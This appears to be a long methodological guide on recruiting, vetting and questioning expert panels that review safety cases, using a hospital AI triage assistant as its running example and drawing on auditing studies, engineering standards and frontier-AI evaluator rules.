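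Nobody will know ρ for a real panel, but the hospital can still lower it by recruiting people who trained in different places, do different jobs and would look for different problems. Eight of the 16 elicitation guidelines in *Review of SEE guidelines* recommend diversity of opinion, specialism or institution, while only one recommends diversity of age, gender and culture. EFSA also warns that adding like-minded judges raises a group's confidence without making it more accurate. It advises against panels whose members all know each other well, or that form around one leading figure.

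Recommendations of five or eight experts refer to people who all answer the same question. In the triage grid, only two of the six panel members can properly judge the rota, so that item effectively has two evaluators. Two is tolerable for finding flaws, because only one person needs to notice the missing Sunday nurse. It is much less adequate if the hospital wants a numerical estimate, and if the verdict depends on that estimate, the item needs closer to five competent evaluators.

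People also drop out. In the reef study, 24% of participants withdrew between rounds, mostly because they had taken on too much. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people to allow for dropouts. At a 24% dropout rate, a panel of six would have only about a one-in-five chance of keeping everybody. A paid panel should do better, but the triage grid has no spare evaluator in four of its five rows. Eight evaluators would be sensible for the hospital, adding another night nurse and another person who knows safety arguments.

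### Finding candidates

The easiest way to find experts is to ask the ones you already know, and then ask the people they name. EFSA calls this snowballing and warns that it usually stays inside one professional network, because experts tend to recommend people with similar opinions, backgrounds and interests. In the reef study, participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. The women were somewhat more accurate on average and were better calibrated, though they gave wider ranges. This is only one study, and the researchers did not know the proportion of women in the field, but the result doesn't seem to support relying on nominations. EFSA suggests asking each expert to name a "counter-expert", someone known to disagree with them.

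An open call reaches people whom nobody would have nominated. It also attracts those with time to spare or a strong opinion about the product, and probably misses busy staff such as night nurses. A standing register, kept by a regulator or a professional body, is quick to use, but it lists only people who chose to join, and their entries go out of date. EFSA uses both methods. It keeps a database of scientists willing to work with it and renews its scientific panels every five years. According to EFSA's *External experts*, panel members are offered training and contact with colleagues from other disciplines, which a one-off hospital panel will struggle to match.

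EFSA cautions that its database will seldom be enough to choose experts for a specific question. Searching publications is also insufficient, since it favours academics and leaves out researchers who failed to replicate a result and then could not publish. Hemming and colleagues saw no clear difference in performance between people they had found in different ways, so no single search method seems to produce better judges. Using several methods is still useful because each misses different people.

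Whichever route the hospital chooses, it should approach more people than it needs and tell them how many days the work will take. EFSA recommends paying a modest fee for significant work. It also recommends telling experts at the outset that they cannot veto the result, so that anyone who objects can decline before the panel depends on them.

Qualified outsiders are much scarcer for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. When Barrett and colleagues published their review of Google DeepMind's safety case in April 2026, the closest related work they knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. Very few people have therefore judged such a case from outside, and many of those who know the models best work for a developer or have other ties to one. The practical answer is to choose panel members with different expertise. Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers had experience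 between them in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluations, and some had never worked on a safety case before. A commissioning body could likewise pair an aviation safety assessor with a machine learning researcher who is new to assurance cases.

People in such a small field also tend to share assumptions. One of the six reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied, and much of what the team found concerned departures from the structure that method expects. Those findings may all be right, but reviewers from another tradition might have spent the time on something else. If a panel can't find anyone outside its own circle, EFSA recommends asking the members to consider opinions that nobody present holds, and recording the narrow range of expertise as a limitation on the conclusions.

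### Training new evaluators

The best way to bring such newcomers in is the practice workshop that Barrett and colleagues suggest, which uses a small case that another team has already reviewed. The facilitator might run it in a day. The evaluators would spend the morning on a short introduction to claims, argument steps and defeaters, then read the practice case alone and write down every objection they have. In Barrett and colleagues' review of the real case, the reviewers also started with background reading and then listed their concerns independently.

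In the afternoon, the evaluators compare their objections with the earlier team's. The doctor may find that she rejected a step because she doubted one of its premises, although the item asked her to assume they were true. The rail assessor may find that she missed a clinical problem the doctor thought too obvious to write down. Making these mistakes on a practice case does not affect the real review. The day can end with a few seed questions to get the evaluators used to putting numbers on their doubts.

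The earlier team will have missed things too, so the facilitator shouldn't treat its list as an answer key. If the facilitator marks every extra objection as a mistake, the evaluators will learn to review the way the earlier team did. Their errors will then be more alike, which removes much of the benefit of a mixed panel. The facilitator should spend at least as long on objections the earlier team didn't raise as on the ones it did.

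Some training is standard in elicitation. Nine of the 16 guidelines recommend teaching experts about probability, and five recommend example or practice questions. There is much less evidence that training improves a panel's judgement of assurance cases. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes courses that taught EFSA's elicitation methods to its staff and experts and to experts from EU member states, but people can complete a course without judging any better afterwards. A facilitator can get somewhat better evidence by giving the evaluators a second practice case after training and checking whether they find more of its known flaws than they found in the first. If the doctor still can't tell a doubtful premise from an invalid step, she can stay on the panel for the medical items and leave W to somebody else.

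## Independence and conflicts of interest

The nurse who assesses hospital software would fill two gaps in the triage grid. Suppose she advised the company that makes the assistant until last spring, and still has lunch every month with its head of testing. The hospital could drop her, exclude her from some items, or keep her and tell readers about the lunches. The right choice depends on how her ties to the company could affect her answers and whether anyone else can judge the nurses' hourly check.

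Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. This is a stricter standard than distance from the developer, which is how people usually think of independence.

The body that commissions a review can also put pressure on the panel. The hospital pays these evaluators, which removes one way the company could influence them. But the hospital wants the assistant running in March, and a nurse from its emergency department would be judging a rota that her manager drew up. Evaluators should therefore declare their ties to both the company and the hospital.

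### Ties and remedies

A commissioning body can exclude a candidate whose ties create a conflict of interest, or have her sit out the items they affect (recusal). It can also require a minimum gap between the ties and the review (a cooling-off period), pay her through a third party, or keep her on the panel and publish the ties.

| Tie | Example from the triage panel | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
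|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the review | The hospital pays the evaluators and wants the assistant running in March | A flat fee, fixed in advance, ideally through a third party | Whether an evaluator hopes for repeat work |
| Shares or options | The statistician owns shares in the company | Exclusion, unless she sells first | Shares that nobody can sell quickly |
| Past employment | The software nurse advised the company until last spring | A cooling-off period | Old loyalties and old grudges |
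| Hoped-for employment | The rail assessor has applied for a job there | Exclusion, and a cooling-off period after the review for everyone else | Hopes that nobody declares |
| Authorship of the evidence | The diagnostics doctor designed the company's test | Recusal from every item that depends on the test | One fewer judge for those items |
| Friendship | The software nurse has lunch with the head of testing | Disclosure, and recusal from the friend's work | Friendships that grow during the review |
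| Public commitment to a view | The emergency doctor has campaigned against AI triage | Disclosure, and a colleague who leans the other way | Two people who will not budge |
| Need for access | A researcher uses the company's system in her other work | A written promise that access will continue whatever she finds | The company's goodwill afterwards |

A flat fee removes only part of the conflict of interest that pay creates. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that payment should not depend on the result, but that an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on it. Rules in other professions treat an auditing firm as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. A freelance assessor can easily depend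 on one client more than a firm does, so the hospital should ask what share of her income comes from the company.

The same paper would bar anyone who directly holds shares in the developer from leading an audit, and would require everyone else on the team to declare their holdings. This is a compromise, since many of the people who understand frontier AI own part of a company that builds it. But a panel has no lead auditor and every evaluator's answers count, so the bar on direct holdings should probably apply to all of them. Evaluators who hold shares through an index fund need only declare them.

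Cooling-off periods suit ties that weaken with time, such as a former employee's loyalty, which may fade in a year or two. The doctor who designed the company's test has a permanent conflict, so she has to be recused from any item that depends on her view of the test. She cannot judge whether the test report supports S1, and she should not give her overall confidence in T, because that depends on how much she trusts her own test. She can still judge W, because for that item she assumes S1 is true and considers what follows.

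Recusal also reduces the number of spare evaluators. The grid lists two people who can judge S1, so if the doctor is recused, only the statistician is left. The hospital needs to know this while it is still recruiting.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) accepts disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts, but describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain, and calls for research on when they sway evaluators. Excluding everyone with a published view would remove most people who have thought about the subject. The hospital could instead ask each evaluator to write down, before she opens the case, what evidence would change her mind. If the campaigning doctor can't name any, she should give evidence to the panel rather than sit on it.

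The declaration form should ask for facts, because an evaluator asked "Do you have a conflict of interest?" is likely to answer "no", usually in good faith. The form should ask what the company and the hospital have paid her in the past three years, whether she has discussed a job with either, which of the listed documents she worked on, which of the authors she knows socially, and what she has said in public about systems like this one. The facilitator should ask again before each round, since she could receive a job offer during the review.

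The hospital records its decision about each evaluator's ties, with reasons, before anyone answers the questionnaire. If it waited until the answers were in, it could use a tie such as a monthly lunch as an excuse to remove an evaluator whose answers it disliked.

### Independence by degrees

Engineering standards have required independent checking for decades, and they ask for more of it as the possible harm grows.

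IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets three degrees of independence for assessors: an independent person, department or organisation. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. An assessment of how a system was designed and built requires at least an independent person at SIL 1 and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the degree depends on how novel and complex the design is and how much experience people have with similar designs.

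ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades reviewer independence from I0 to I3. At I0 the standard recommends a review, which anyone but the author may do. I1 makes that review compulsory. I2 requires a reviewer from another team, with a different immediate manager. I3 requires a reviewer from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority to release the product. A safety case for the most hazardous functions in a car needs an I3 review.

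DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, requires independence for particular tasks. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives at Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 33 of them (46%) require independence. The figure is 21 of 69 (30%) at Level B, 8 of 62 (13%) at Level C and 5 of 26 (19%) at Level D. The share rises at Level D because the guidance drops most of the objectives that don't require independence but keeps more than half of those that do. A commissioning body with a small budget could follow this approach and assign its most independent evaluators to the items where a mistake would do most harm.

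These scales are useful for describing who checked what. The OpenAI colleague who writes a dissent report on another team's safety case would be at about I2 if the two teams have different bosses. An outside panel is at the top of both the IEC and ISO scales. But both scales measure how far the evaluator is from the author on an organisation chart, and a distant evaluator can still do a poor job.

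### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe near one of the tanks. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, examined at length in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

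BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence project team responsible for the aircraft. QinetiQ, a separate company, was the team's independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% "unclassified", and did not disclose those figures at the 2004 meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ's representative raised no serious questions at the meeting, and the company later signed off the work without having read BAE's reports.

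QinetiQ was formally independent, because it worked for the customer and not for the safety case's author. The project team could have asked what QinetiQ had read, but Haddon-Cave describes a widespread assumption among the people involved that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. The author, customer and checker therefore all saw the safety case as paperwork. Rushby cites the inquiry as a reason to worry about confirmation bias, and no amount of organisational separation will remove a bias that all three parties share.

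The hospital can easily guard against the plainer failure by asking evaluators to cite the documents and page numbers on which they base each answer. "I have not read this" should be an acceptable answer, and an evaluator who gives it should still be paid. The facilitator can then list the documents that nobody has read. If an evaluator approves S3 without citing the rota or the records of the nurses' checks, her approval is of little use to the hospital.

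Shared assumptions are harder to catch, so it helps to have at least one evaluator from a field where nobody takes the product's safety for granted. This is another reason to keep the rail assessor.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best evidence on how evaluators are paid comes from audits of industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. High-polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

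The system already had many of the safeguards that people usually propose. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, much less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

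The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
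- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within ten days or so. Auditors knew about the 20% but not which readings it would be.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

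Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the repeat reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false pass, a fall of about 80%, and their pollution readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut their pollution the most.

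The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant could no longer choose them or set their pay, and when someone might check their reports, so the change was not due to better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each.

The study can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the researchers introduced them all together except the accuracy bonus, which came later. They have non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a generous fee without repeat readings leaves room for a bribe, and repeat readings are less effective if a lenient auditor can still attract clients. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

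The pressure to please a paying client should also apply to a panel that judges arguments, since it does not depend on what the auditor examines. It is probably stronger in frontier AI, where an evaluator who loses one developer's goodwill has only a few other potential clients. The experiment is less relevant to a doctor who joins one hospital panel in her life, because she has little repeat business to protect.

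Repeat checks transfer poorly from emissions measurements to assurance cases. A second technician can measure a chimney's sulphur dioxide the following week, but no instrument can measure whether an argument is good. The nearest substitute is to have someone outside the panel judge a random fifth of the items separately, then ask both people to explain any large difference. The explanations are useful, but the second reader may be the one who is wrong. Paying evaluators by how well they match the second reader's judgements would teach them to guess her opinion, and the hospital would lose the lone objections it most needs to hear. It makes more sense to pay a bonus for finding flaws that the facilitator has planted in a practice case.

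An auditor who writes down a reading he never took knows he is being dishonest, but an evaluator who likes the company will more often just find its argument convincing. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Incentives that stop conscious lying may do less to prevent sincere leniency, so the remedy for leniency is to choose evaluators who are not involved with the company.

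Random assignment needs a pool of qualified people. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. The hospital could find three or four suitable night nurses and choose two at random, which takes little effort and prevents anyone from picking the agreeable ones. In frontier AI, the pool may be too small for random assignment to make much difference.

The fee is the easiest part to copy. If the hospital pays for two days of work when the evidence takes six days to read, the fee is too low for a proper review, as was the 10,000 rupees that plants in Gujarat paid for an audit.

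### The rules for AI evaluators

The AI field has begun to write its own rules, most of them voluntary. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended querying of the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard also forbids payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

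AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have access. Adan and colleagues looked at who controls that access in twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. Evaluators who designed the work but did not control the computers, data, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. Even if nobody threatens them, such evaluators can feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access later. A panel that can read a developer's test report but has to ask the developer to rerun the test is in a similar position, and the panel should mention this in its own report.

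*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than AEF-1. It calls for public registers of conflicts, cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and developers, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. For its second-highest level of assurance, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Several contributors to each document work for organisations that assess AI models, so future auditors have played a large part in writing the rules for auditors. They know the practical problems very well, but they also have a reason to prefer rules that are easy for them to follow.

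Some of this is law in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 sets up a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose models, whose members must be independent of any AI provider, take instructions from no one and publicly declare their interests. The EU's Code of Practice for such models requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The companies still hire these evaluators themselves, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A new Illinois law, SB 315, keeps the same arrangement, requiring large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year.

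Proposals for changing who pays have not got far. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of the year. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No developer would then pay its own assessor directly, but an industry that runs the fund could still prefer lenient assessors. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* was still urging lawmakers to make companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator, which is the proposal closest to the Gujarat design.

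Evaluators' access has changed faster. In 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees and usually work in the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to assess companies continuously. Evaluators would learn far more this way than from a written case, but people who work together for a year tend to become friends. Rotating the evaluators would limit this, though each new evaluator would need weeks to learn what the previous one knew.

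### A disclosure to examine

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research is an example of evaluator disclosure. In an appendix, METR explains that it worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic examined the review before publication, mainly so that it could remove sensitive information. METR was free to tell readers if anything had been removed, and it reports that nothing was. As with the sabotage review, Anthropic could veto publication but let METR announce that a review was under way. METR aims to end this veto power.

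According to the appendix, METR received the non-public material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the original and updated reviews on 27 April. METR published both and recommends that readers start with the original. This is good practice because developers should be able to correct factual mistakes in a draft, and publishing both versions lets readers see what changed after the developer replied.

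The veto over publication is the weak point, even though Anthropic did not use it. METR's verdict went against the report and Anthropic still let the verdict be published, which counts in favour of both. But readers see only the reviews that developers allow to be published, so they could not tell if developers had blocked one critical review in three.

METR's account of the process does not cover who paid for the work, or whether any reviewer owned shares in Anthropic, had worked there or hoped to work there. Those facts may be on record elsewhere, but readers need them next to the verdict. A hospital panel could disclose the same kind of information in half a page, with one line for each evaluator and one for each recusal.

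The terms were better in one respect for METR's assessment of AI agents at four companies earlier in 2026, because the companies had no right to approve METR's report. However, they could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, which in effect gave each company a veto over the part of the report about itself. METR describes the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

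Charnock and colleagues suggest terms that a panel could adopt almost word for word. Under these terms, the developer may remove sensitive information on narrow, agreed grounds. The evaluators keep editorial control, so nobody can remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If removing information affects the conclusions, the evaluators say so in the report.

### Losing the people who know most

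Applying all these remedies strictly could leave a panel that has no conflicts of interest but doesn't understand the system. The people who know a frontier model's weaknesses often helped build it, own shares in the company, or both. Long cooling-off periods also make evaluation a less attractive job, because they restrict where people can work next. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every shareholder could leave too few qualified auditors, and accept that a long cooling-off period may sometimes be too restrictive.

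People with conflicts of interest can share what they know with the panel without judging the assurance case themselves. For example, the company's former head of data can spend a morning explaining how her team chose the test cases, and then leave. But witnesses choose what to mention, and panel members from outside the company may not know what to ask. The panel should therefore hear from someone who left the company unhappily as well as someone who left on good terms, and give both accounts slightly less weight.

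Brundage and colleagues would also let recent employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without such ties. The lead might simply sign whatever the subcontractor writes. They reply that this could happen under any set of rules, and that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. On a panel, a recent employee could check whether a test was run as the report describes, while the evaluators decide what the result proves.

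Excluding experts who have conflicts of interest may also do less harm than it seems. Burgman and colleagues found little relation between experts' standing and their accuracy in the workshops they ran, so losing the most famous expert in the field probably won't do serious harm. But outsiders may lack local knowledge. Even a very able one may not guess that the nurses fill in the hourly log at the end of the shift.

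If the panel needs someone who has a conflict of interest, the facilitator can compare the verdict on each item she judged with and without her answers. The conflict hardly matters if the verdict stays the same, but if it changes, the hospital needs another judge before it relies on that item. This comparison works only if the panel members answered separately, before she could persuade the others.

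The hospital can easily take the software nurse off the panel because it recruited spares. With a second night nurse and another person who knows safety arguments, S3 and W each have two competent judges without her. The hospital can still ask her in for an hour to explain what the company's staff say about the nurses' check when no customers are present, as far as her contract with the company allows.

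## Writing the questionnaire

The hospital drafted items before it chose its evaluators, because it needed the items for the expertise grid. It now has to turn those drafts into questions that eight people, each reading alone, will understand in the same way.

Each item should ask for a rating, the reason for it, what would change the evaluator's mind, and whether she is competent to judge the matter. The company can't do much with a rating of 4 out of 9 unless it knows the reason. An evaluator who explains what would change her mind is in effect requesting evidence, and the facilitator can pass that request on. If the emergency doctor says that she is guessing about test statistics, readers won't mistake her guess for the statistician's judgement.

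### From the diagram to a list of items

The facilitator starts with the diagram of the case and numbers everything in it. The triage case gives twelve items: four claims, three documents, three steps from a document to a claim, the reasoning step W, and the assumption that patients can describe their symptoms. Different parts of a case need different questions:

- For a document: is it what the company describes, and did competent people produce it?
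- For a step from a document to a claim: if the document is accurate, how well does it support the claim?
- For a reasoning step: if the premises are true, does the conclusion follow?
- For an assumption: how often is it false in this department, and what happens to the patient then?
- For a claim: taking everything into account, how confident are you that it is true?

On the same plan, CERN's case would give at least 315 items and require 1,260 or more answers from each evaluator. A panel with a case that size should write items only for the branches it has chosen to read closely. *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) describes a method that reduces the work further. Evaluators rate only the facts and assumptions at the bottom of the case and the justification for each step, and software calculates the rest. It is still worth asking evaluators directly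 for their confidence in T, because they may know something about the waiting room that is not in the case. That item should come last, so that their overall opinion does not influence their other answers.

Some boxes in a diagram need more than one item. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) tells authors to put one claim in each box, and gives "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults" as an example that needs two. S3 also combines two claims, that a nurse reviews every unflagged case and that the review happens within an hour. An evaluator who thinks the nurses review every case, but often after ninety minutes, can't answer a single item on S3 accurately. The facilitator should write one item about whether every case is reviewed and another about whether reviews happen within an hour.

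Items should also use the same words as the case, and do so consistently. Early drafts of the CERN case used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and Viger and colleagues found that reviewers could not tell whether the words meant different things. The team had to agree on a set of terms and rewrite the case. The hospital needs only a one-page glossary, but it has to cover "emergency", "unattended" and "review".

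An item should also point to a section of a document, not the whole document. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Evaluators who have to search for the right page will read different pages and then disagree.

The questionnaire needs one open item: "What should be in this case that isn't?" This is because a list of items built from the diagram won't cover anything the company left out. Evaluators should answer the open item after reading the case but before seeing the other items, which would direct their attention to what the company included.

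### Items for S2 and W

A bad item for S2 would be "Do you agree that the test cases are realistic and cover the full range of patients?" The wording encourages evaluators to say yes. It also combines two questions, since every test case could be realistic while none involves a child. "The full range" could mean this hospital's patients or all patients. An evaluator could also answer without opening a record.

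A bad item for W would be "Is the company's argument that the assistant is safe convincing?" An evaluator who doubts the test report will say no, and so will one who accepts the report but sees that nobody has to respond to a flag. The company needs to know which objection the evaluator has. "Safe" is also much broader than T, which concerns only patients with emergencies who go unattended.

Better versions might look like this:

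| Part | S2: do the test cases resemble the patients? | W: does T follow from S1, S2 and S3? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Could you match test cases to admissions records yourself, follow a colleague's matching, or neither? | Could you find gaps in an argument like this yourself, follow a colleague's objections, or neither? |
| Rating | Take the department's last 100 emergencies, leaving out patients who arrived unconscious. How many have a similar test case, with similar symptoms described in a similar way? Give your lowest, highest and best number. | Suppose S1, S2 and S3 are all true, even if you doubt them. Could a patient with an emergency still go unattended? How acceptable is the step from these claims to T, and how sure are you? |
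| Reason | Which records and test cases did you compare? Describe a patient who has no match. | Describe how it could happen, step by step, and roughly how often. |
| What would change your answer | What record or test would move your best number by ten or more? | What further claim, if true, would prevent it? |

The S2 item leaves out unconscious patients because the company's assumption excludes them and a separate item covers them. "Similar" still leaves room for judgement, but the evaluator can now count patients, and a colleague can look up the patient she describes. In the last part of the W item, evaluators list the side conditions that the company should have written down. If an evaluator answers W with "they tested too few cases", she is objecting to S1, and the facilitator can ask her to answer W again.

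The question about W needs a follow-up for each premise, such as "If S3 were false and S1 and S2 true, would T be false, unknown or still partly supported?" Cyra and Górski distinguish steps in which one false premise invalidates the inference from steps in which it only weakens the conclusion. One evaluator may see the nurse's check as a backup for the assistant, while another thinks the conclusion depends on it. Anyone who later combines the ratings will need to know which view each evaluator took.

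### Borrowing from published review methods

Tim Kelly of the University of York set out four stages for reviewing an assurance case in 2007, and SCSC still recommends them:

1. Comprehension: find the claims, evidence, assumptions and context.
2. Well-formedness: look for circular arguments, claims with no support and evidence with no role.
3. Expressive sufficiency: check that the author has explained enough for a reader to follow each step.
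4. Criticism and defeat: decide whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion.

The stages get harder, and SCSC suggests stopping when a case fails one. An argument may look weak at the last stage only because its author explained it badly. The facilitator can do most of the first three stages before the panel starts, and send W back to the company if it is still one line long. This avoids paying panel members to check for missing documents, such as the rota.

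For the last stage, SCSC lists six things that can make support insufficient, and each gives the facilitator a question to ask about a step:

- Coverage: do the premises deal with the whole conclusion? The tests may have included no children.
- Dependency: do two strands of evidence share a flaw? The company may have used the same incomplete admissions records twice.
- Definition: is the claim too narrow to be useful? SCSC's example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.
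- Directness: does the evidence concern the result, or only the process? A rota is indirect evidence that a nurse came.
- Relevance: does the evidence concern this version, in this place?
- Robustness: did the system pass comfortably, or only just?

SCSC then adds an audit of the evidence. The reviewer checks that each document exists and supports the claim, and considers how many mistakes the document contains and who reviewed it.

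Kelly's stages help reviewers tell a badly written argument from a weak one. They are less help in finding what is missing, which SCSC admits takes extensive knowledge of the subject. SCSC also warns reviewers against overdoing the last stage. Its example is a driver doing 80 mph who appears to be breaking the speed limit but is on a private road. A determined reviewer can always think of a fact like this, which is why the W item includes "roughly how often".

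*Assurance Case Templates* (Chowdhury, 2021) lists five criteria for the structure of a case (syntax, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency) and seven for its content: a convincing basis, rigour, the quality of the hazard analysis, completeness, repeated arguments, ALARP and confidence. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a common British test of whether a developer has reduced a risk far enough. Kelly has no separate stage for the hazard analysis or for ALARP, and both deserve questionnaire items about the case as a whole. Without them, a panel could approve every step of the triage case and not notice that a cheap alarm on the nurse's phone would halve the remaining risk.

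Chowdhury gives separate guidance for developers and external reviewers, which is useful because reviewers can't fix what they find. But his headings are too broad to use as questionnaire items. A company that scored 6 for rigour wouldn't know which step to repair. He applied the criteria to a simple case study and, in an appendix, to two outside safety cases, though he used only two of the structure criteria on one of them. This shows that a reviewer can apply the criteria, but it is little evidence that they help anyone find more flaws.

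For the reasoning itself, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 fallacies. It draws on five general lists by philosophers and other writers, and on three real safety cases, two for European air traffic and one for a radioactive waste store in Switzerland. It sorts the fallacies into eight groups, which are all a reviewer needs to know to start looking: circular reasoning, diversions, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omitted evidence and misleading language.

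The real cases contained some good examples. One contained a claim that there was sufficient evidence for the validity of a flight crew training course's design, but three of its four premises established only that somebody had specified parts of the course. Another contained an argument that a whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The triage case has a similar weak point in the handover from the assistant to the nurse.

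Two of the researchers reviewed each case separately. In the case about vertical distances between aircraft, one found 15 flaws and the other 18, but only four were the same. Part of the difference came from one bad inference that appeared many times. One reviewer marked only the first few instances, while the other marked them all. A questionnaire should therefore include instructions on whether to report repeated flaws. Repeats don't explain all of the difference, because each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages.

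The list is deliberately incomplete. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that people who write safety cases do not set out to deceive, and they left out wishful thinking since nobody openly argues that a system is safe because they want it to be. They also left out errors of formal logic, which software can check for in purely deductive arguments. Cyra and Górski point out that lists of this kind do not address the strength of the evidence. When Greenwell and colleagues published the list, they had not yet tested whether it makes reviewers more accurate.

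The hospital could print the eight groups on a card for evaluators to consult while writing their reasons, but it shouldn't make them name the fallacy. A nurse who writes "nobody checks who picks up the phone" has done her job, and she doesn't need to know whether that counts as omitted evidence or oversimplification.

### Choosing an answer format

No single format suits every item, so a questionnaire will probably need several.

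| Format | Where it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Facts that an evaluator can check, such as whether the report covers release 2.1 | A narrow yes looks the same as an emphatic one |
| A scale from 1 to 9 | Quick ratings that the facilitator wants to compare across the panel | One person's 6 is another's 4, and people with nothing to say choose 5 |
| A probability or number with a range | Anything the evaluator can count, or that somebody can check later | People tend to be overconfident, and may resist putting a number on an argument |
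| Cyra and Górski's two-part scale | Argument steps, and how well evidence supports a claim | Evaluators need examples before they use the words in the same way |

On the two-part scale, an evaluator first chooses a decision: acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable. She then chooses one of six levels of confidence in it, from "for sure" down to "lack of confidence". Cyra and Górski convert the answers into numbers to calculate support for the top claim, but a panel can use the scale without doing this.

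Suppose the statistician has spent two days on the test report and finds its support for S1 tolerable, with very high confidence. The night nurse has only skimmed the summary and also finds it tolerable, with very low confidence. On a single scale from 1 to 9, they might both give a 6. With the two-part scale, the facilitator can see that the nurse needs more time with the report or should leave the judgement to somebody else, while the company needs a better test to satisfy the statistician. "Opposable" is an odd word in English, and a hospital might prefer "weak", as long as it defines the term.

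A scale from 1 to 9 can serve the same purpose if the facilitator describes each point in words and adds a separate question about confidence. For example, 7 might mean "I would accept this step if the company fixed the wording". Without such descriptions, an average of 6.2 is not very informative.

### Why "no evidence" needs its own answer

Suppose the company has supplied no records of the nurses' checks. An evaluator who has to rate S3 from 1 to 9 might choose 1 because the company has proved nothing, or 5 because she has no idea. Another might choose 7 because nurses are usually conscientious. The average would look like a middling rating of the evidence, even though the evaluators had no evidence to rate.

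Cyra and Górski's scale distinguishes an evaluator who has no evidence from one who has good evidence on both sides to weigh. They give "lack of confidence" a value of zero, which means that nothing supports the claim and nothing counts against it. At zero, it makes no difference which of the four decisions the evaluator chose.

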